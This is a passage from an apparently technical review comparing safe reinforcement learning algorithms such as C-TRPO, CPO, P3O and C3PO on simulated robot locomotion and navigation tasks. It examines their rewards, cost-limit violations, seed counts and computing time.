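C-TRPO and CPO earn almost the same reward, differing by less than 2 per cent on the locomotion tasks. C-TRPO's cost regret is lower by 82 per cent on Ant, 91 per cent on HalfCheetah and 70 per cent on Hopper. These are the only three of the eight tasks where the confidence intervals don't overlap. C-TRPO has higher regret on Humanoid, but the difference hardly matters because both methods violated the limit very little there.

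Changing the distance made almost no difference to cost regret on PointGoal, CarButton and PointPush, probably because the barrier acts only while the policy is safe. C-TRPO ended its CarButton run 11.8 above the cost limit, and its regret corresponds to an average excess of 12.6 per update if training consisted of 500 updates, as it did for Belouadah and colleagues. On PointGoal, the final excess was 4.6 and the average, under the same assumption, was 4.9. If so, the agent must have spent much of its training above the limit, where C-TRPO and CPO take the same recovery step. Milosevic and colleagues observe that violations become rarer during training in most environments, but these two tasks show no clear sign of this.

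C-TRPO had violations on every task, although its exact trust region contains only safe policies. Of these four methods, only P3O had zero cost regret on any task, and only on Humanoid.

P3O is C-TRPO's most serious competitor. It had lower cost regret on six of the eight tasks, and it needs neither a linear solve nor a line search. Milosevic and colleagues write that P3O achieves low regret at the expense of reward because it ends with a wide margin. This is true of RacecarCircle and PointGoal, where P3O learned very little, but on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper it earned within about 2 per cent of C-TRPO's reward with almost no violations. For walking within a speed limit, these results favour P3O, the simpler method. However, P3O failed badly on CarButton, where its regret was almost twice C-TRPO's.

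PCPO had about the same regret as C-TRPO on Ant and HalfCheetah but earned roughly half the reward, which fits the argument that PCPO's projection cancels part of each step. In a comparison separate from the C-TRPO experiments, *SteinGate* (2026) also found that CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, and that PCPO repeatedly exceeded it.

### What an average over tasks conceals

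C-TRPO exceeded the limit at the end of training on three of eight tasks, yet Milosevic and colleagues classify it as probably safe and CPO as probably unsafe. Their classification uses the interquartile mean, which pools a method's 40 runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. This limits the effect of a few outlying runs, but each discarded quarter contains ten runs, as many as two tasks contribute, so the mean can leave out every run from two tasks where a method exceeded the limit.

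Averaging also lets a low cost on one task offset a violation on another, which doesn't help a user who deploys a robot only on the task with the violation. The plain average of C-TRPO's final costs is 23.3, because its low cost on Humanoid (12.2) offsets much of its high cost on CarButton (36.8). CPO's average is 25.5, so the two methods fall on opposite sides of the limit although they differ by only 2.2. CPO's final cost on CarButton is lower than C-TRPO's.

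A strict cutoff for each task has a different drawback, which is that another set of seeds could easily reverse the result for a method near the cutoff. The C3PO paper calls a method admissible if its average final cost is below 25, so CPO fails on Ant, where its cost is 25.1 with an uncertainty of 11.3.

### C3PO's returns and violations

In the C3PO paper, Milosevic and colleagues claim that their method performs better and enforces constraints more tightly than existing on-policy methods, which learn only from data the current policy has collected. The table gives the paper's final rewards and costs, including those for PPO without a cost limit.

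| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | PPO without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,019 (13.2) | 5,402 (887) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 2,841 (12.1) | 6,583 (976) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,746 (12.2) | 6,138 (783) |
| Hopper | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,621 (17.7) | 1,810 (435) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 40.8 (200) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 26.6 (50.7) |
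| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 18.2 (378) |
| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.9 (42.9) |

The results support this claim only in part. C3PO stayed below the limit on six tasks, often by a wide margin, but it had both a higher reward and a lower cost than C-TRPO only on Hopper and PointPush. It had a lower reward and a higher cost on HalfCheetah, and a lower reward on Humanoid and RacecarCircle. It clearly exceeded the limit on CarButton and PointGoal, with a final cost on CarButton of more than twice the limit. On PointGoal, training without any limit leads to a cost of only 50.7, so C3PO removed just half of the excess.

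The final excess, summed over all eight tasks, is 41.3 for C3PO, 17.9 for P3O, 16.4 for CPO and 9.3 for C-TRPO. By this measure, C3PO enforces the limit least tightly of the four. The interquartile mean gives the opposite impression because it drops the ten runs with the highest cost, most of which are probably C3PO's runs on CarButton and PointGoal.

C3PO's higher reward on PointGoal, 23.8 against 19.3 for C-TRPO, has to be weighed against its violations. CSPO reached the same reward at a cost of 23.7 in its own paper's experiments, so the task doesn't require a choice between that reward and safety.

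C3PO's lead in reward on PointPush is more encouraging because C3PO stayed within the limit there, but its reward of 4.5 has an uncertainty of 2.6.

Final costs don't show whether C3PO is safe during training. The paper's results table omits cost regret, and the paper gives detailed training curves only for selected tasks. A policy with a final cost of 37.9 or 53.4 after 10 million steps is outside the safe set, but it may have left late in training or never have been inside.

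The C-TRPO results in this table differ from those in the earlier paper, but the CPO and P3O results match apart from rounding. On PointGoal, C-TRPO's final cost is 23.3 here, down from 29.6 in the earlier paper, which moves it from unsafe to safe. The difference may come from a change of barrier, from $x\log x$ to the stronger $-\log x$, or from sampling noise.

### An outside comparison

Belouadah and colleagues reran C-TRPO in 2026 on nine tasks, with five seeds each, as one of the baselines for CSPO. They report averages over the last 100 of 500 updates, which reduces the noise of a single final measurement. Seven of the tasks allow a direct comparison with CPO, again with final cost in brackets:

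| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 1,597 (23.2) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal | 19.3 (24.8) | 22.6 (26.9) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PointButton | 6.5 (28.9) | 7.0 (25.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| CarGoal | 23.1 (28.3) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| CarButton | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.70 (23.4) |

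C-TRPO stayed within the cost limit on every locomotion task, including HalfCheetah and Swimmer. It exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, where it also had lower reward and higher cost than CPO, though some of these differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. In their own experiments, Milosevic and colleagues also found that the method works on the speed-limited robots and has trouble with navigation.

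Results on Humanoid differ between the two papers. In the C-TRPO paper, CPO and C-TRPO earned about the same reward. Here CPO and CSPO earned 14 and 19 per cent more than C-TRPO, respectively, and all three had a margin of at least 6.7 left. C-TRPO's reward hardly changed between the papers, while CPO's rose from 5,570 to 6,213, so the setup of a baseline can evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

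CSPO isn't the best method on every task either. On HalfCheetah it earned a reward of 2,008, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 at nearly the same constraint cost of about 15. CSPO had fewer violations than all five other first-order methods on five of the nine tasks, but on Humanoid it had about 100 per run, compared with 36 for CUP, a projection method.

Belouadah and colleagues were also testing their own method, CSPO, and gave it an advantage by setting its correction strength to 0.85 on locomotion tasks and 0.3 on navigation tasks. C-TRPO had no comparable adjustment. C-TRPO also ran with 10 conjugate gradient iterations, while CPO ran with 15. The lower number could hurt C-TRPO near the limit, where its barrier makes the linear system harder to solve, but nobody has measured the effect.

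### How much five seeds can show

Six tasks appear in all three papers. On the four locomotion tasks, C-TRPO's rewards differ by at most about 6 per cent across the papers. Its final cost on CarButton was 36.8, 34.0 and 34.8, so one unusual set of runs does not explain the violation there. On PointGoal the costs were 29.6, 23.3 and 24.8, so it is unclear whether the method is safe on that task.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. The benchmark's main comparisons use ten. Five seeds are enough to detect a large effect. If two methods were equally good, the probability that every run of one would beat every run of the other is 1 in 126 with five seeds per method, and 1 in 10 with three. But a table with ten methods and eight tasks contains hundreds of comparisons, so a few impressive differences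 will arise by chance. C-TRPO's advantage over CPO on Ant and HalfCheetah is too large to be explained this way, but most differences on the navigation tasks could be.

Averages can also hide a failed run. In the original paper, C-TRPO's average reward on Hopper was 1,669, with an interval extending down to about 830, so at least one of the five agents probably learned to hop much worse than the others.

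CRAX tests seven safe learning methods in newly built simulations, for 500 million steps each. None was best on every task. The seven include P3O and a PID multiplier method but not CPO or C-TRPO, so no group without a competing algorithm has yet tested C-TRPO in a large comparison.

All of these tests were run in simulation. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that the C3PO results cover only small simulations with a single constraint per task, and C-TRPO was tested on the same tasks. The geometry has not been tested with several cost limits at once, so its performance in that setting is still theoretical.

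### The price in reward and samples

Compared with PPO without a limit, C-TRPO earns 44 per cent less reward on Ant and 57 per cent less on HalfCheetah, but only 6 per cent less on Humanoid. Most of this loss comes from the limit itself, because a robot that is rewarded for distance but may not run fast will earn less under any method.

In the experiments of Belouadah and colleagues, C-TRPO's return was lower than that of the best policy another method found within the cost limit. The gap was 4 per cent on HalfCheetah, 6 per cent on Ant, 16 per cent on Humanoid and 19 per cent on PointGoal. C-TRPO approaches the limit slowly, so longer training might close part of the gap on Humanoid, where it had used less than two thirds of the permitted cost. Longer training can't close the gap on PointGoal in the same way, because the cost there was already 24.8, close to the limit.

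On a physical machine running at 50 steps per second, ten million steps take 56 hours of uninterrupted operation, not counting resets and repairs. That may be acceptable for a robot arm in a laboratory, but hardly for a walking robot that falls over thousands of times while it learns.

TRPO takes only one policy step per batch of data, which adds to the number of samples it needs. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PPO, which went through each batch ten times, on four walking tasks without cost limits. After a million steps, PPO's reward was 3,107 on HalfCheetah and 709 on Ant, compared with 1,413 and 332 for TRPO. On the other two tasks, TRPO was about 20 per cent behind. TRPO's results varied much less between seeds. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only three seeds and PPO's standard deviation on HalfCheetah was 1,489.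 The gap may also shrink with longer training, since C-TRPO roughly matched P3O on the locomotion tasks after 10 million steps.

### Computing time

Sun and colleagues also timed the updates. On HalfCheetah, an iteration took about 30 seconds with TRPO and about 4 with PPO, so a million steps took 4.1 hours and 0.6 hours respectively. They were promoting their own first-order method, which runs about as fast as PPO, and had no reason to optimise their version of TRPO.

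Part of the sevenfold difference probably comes from the software. At 30 seconds per iteration, the total of 4.1 hours implies roughly 490 iterations, each with about 2,000 recorded steps. Thirty seconds is long for so little data and a network with two layers of 256 units. TRPO's ten conjugate gradient iterations and PPO's ten passes over the data should require a similar order of computation.

Larger batches reduce the total time spent on fixed overhead because a run needs fewer updates. Belouadah and colleagues collect 20,000 steps per update, so a run of 10 million steps has only 500 updates. An extra 26 seconds per update would add 3.6 hours to the run, although a larger batch also makes each update slower.

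These timings are for plain TRPO, and C-TRPO mainly adds a cost critic to it. Milosevic and colleagues write in the C3PO paper that C-TRPO scales poorly because it relies on TRPO's update.

The share of training time spent on the update depends on how fast the simulation runs. Tomilin and colleagues identify simulation on ordinary processors as the main bottleneck, and training on their benchmark is up to 200 times faster because the simulation runs on a graphics processor. If collecting a batch takes 100 seconds and a second-order update takes 5, the update accounts for about 5 per cent of the total. If collecting the same batch takes half a second, the update accounts for 91 per cent, and a first-order method such as C3PO saves most of the training time. On a physical robot, the update is a small share of the total because 20,000 steps at 50 per second take almost seven minutes to collect.
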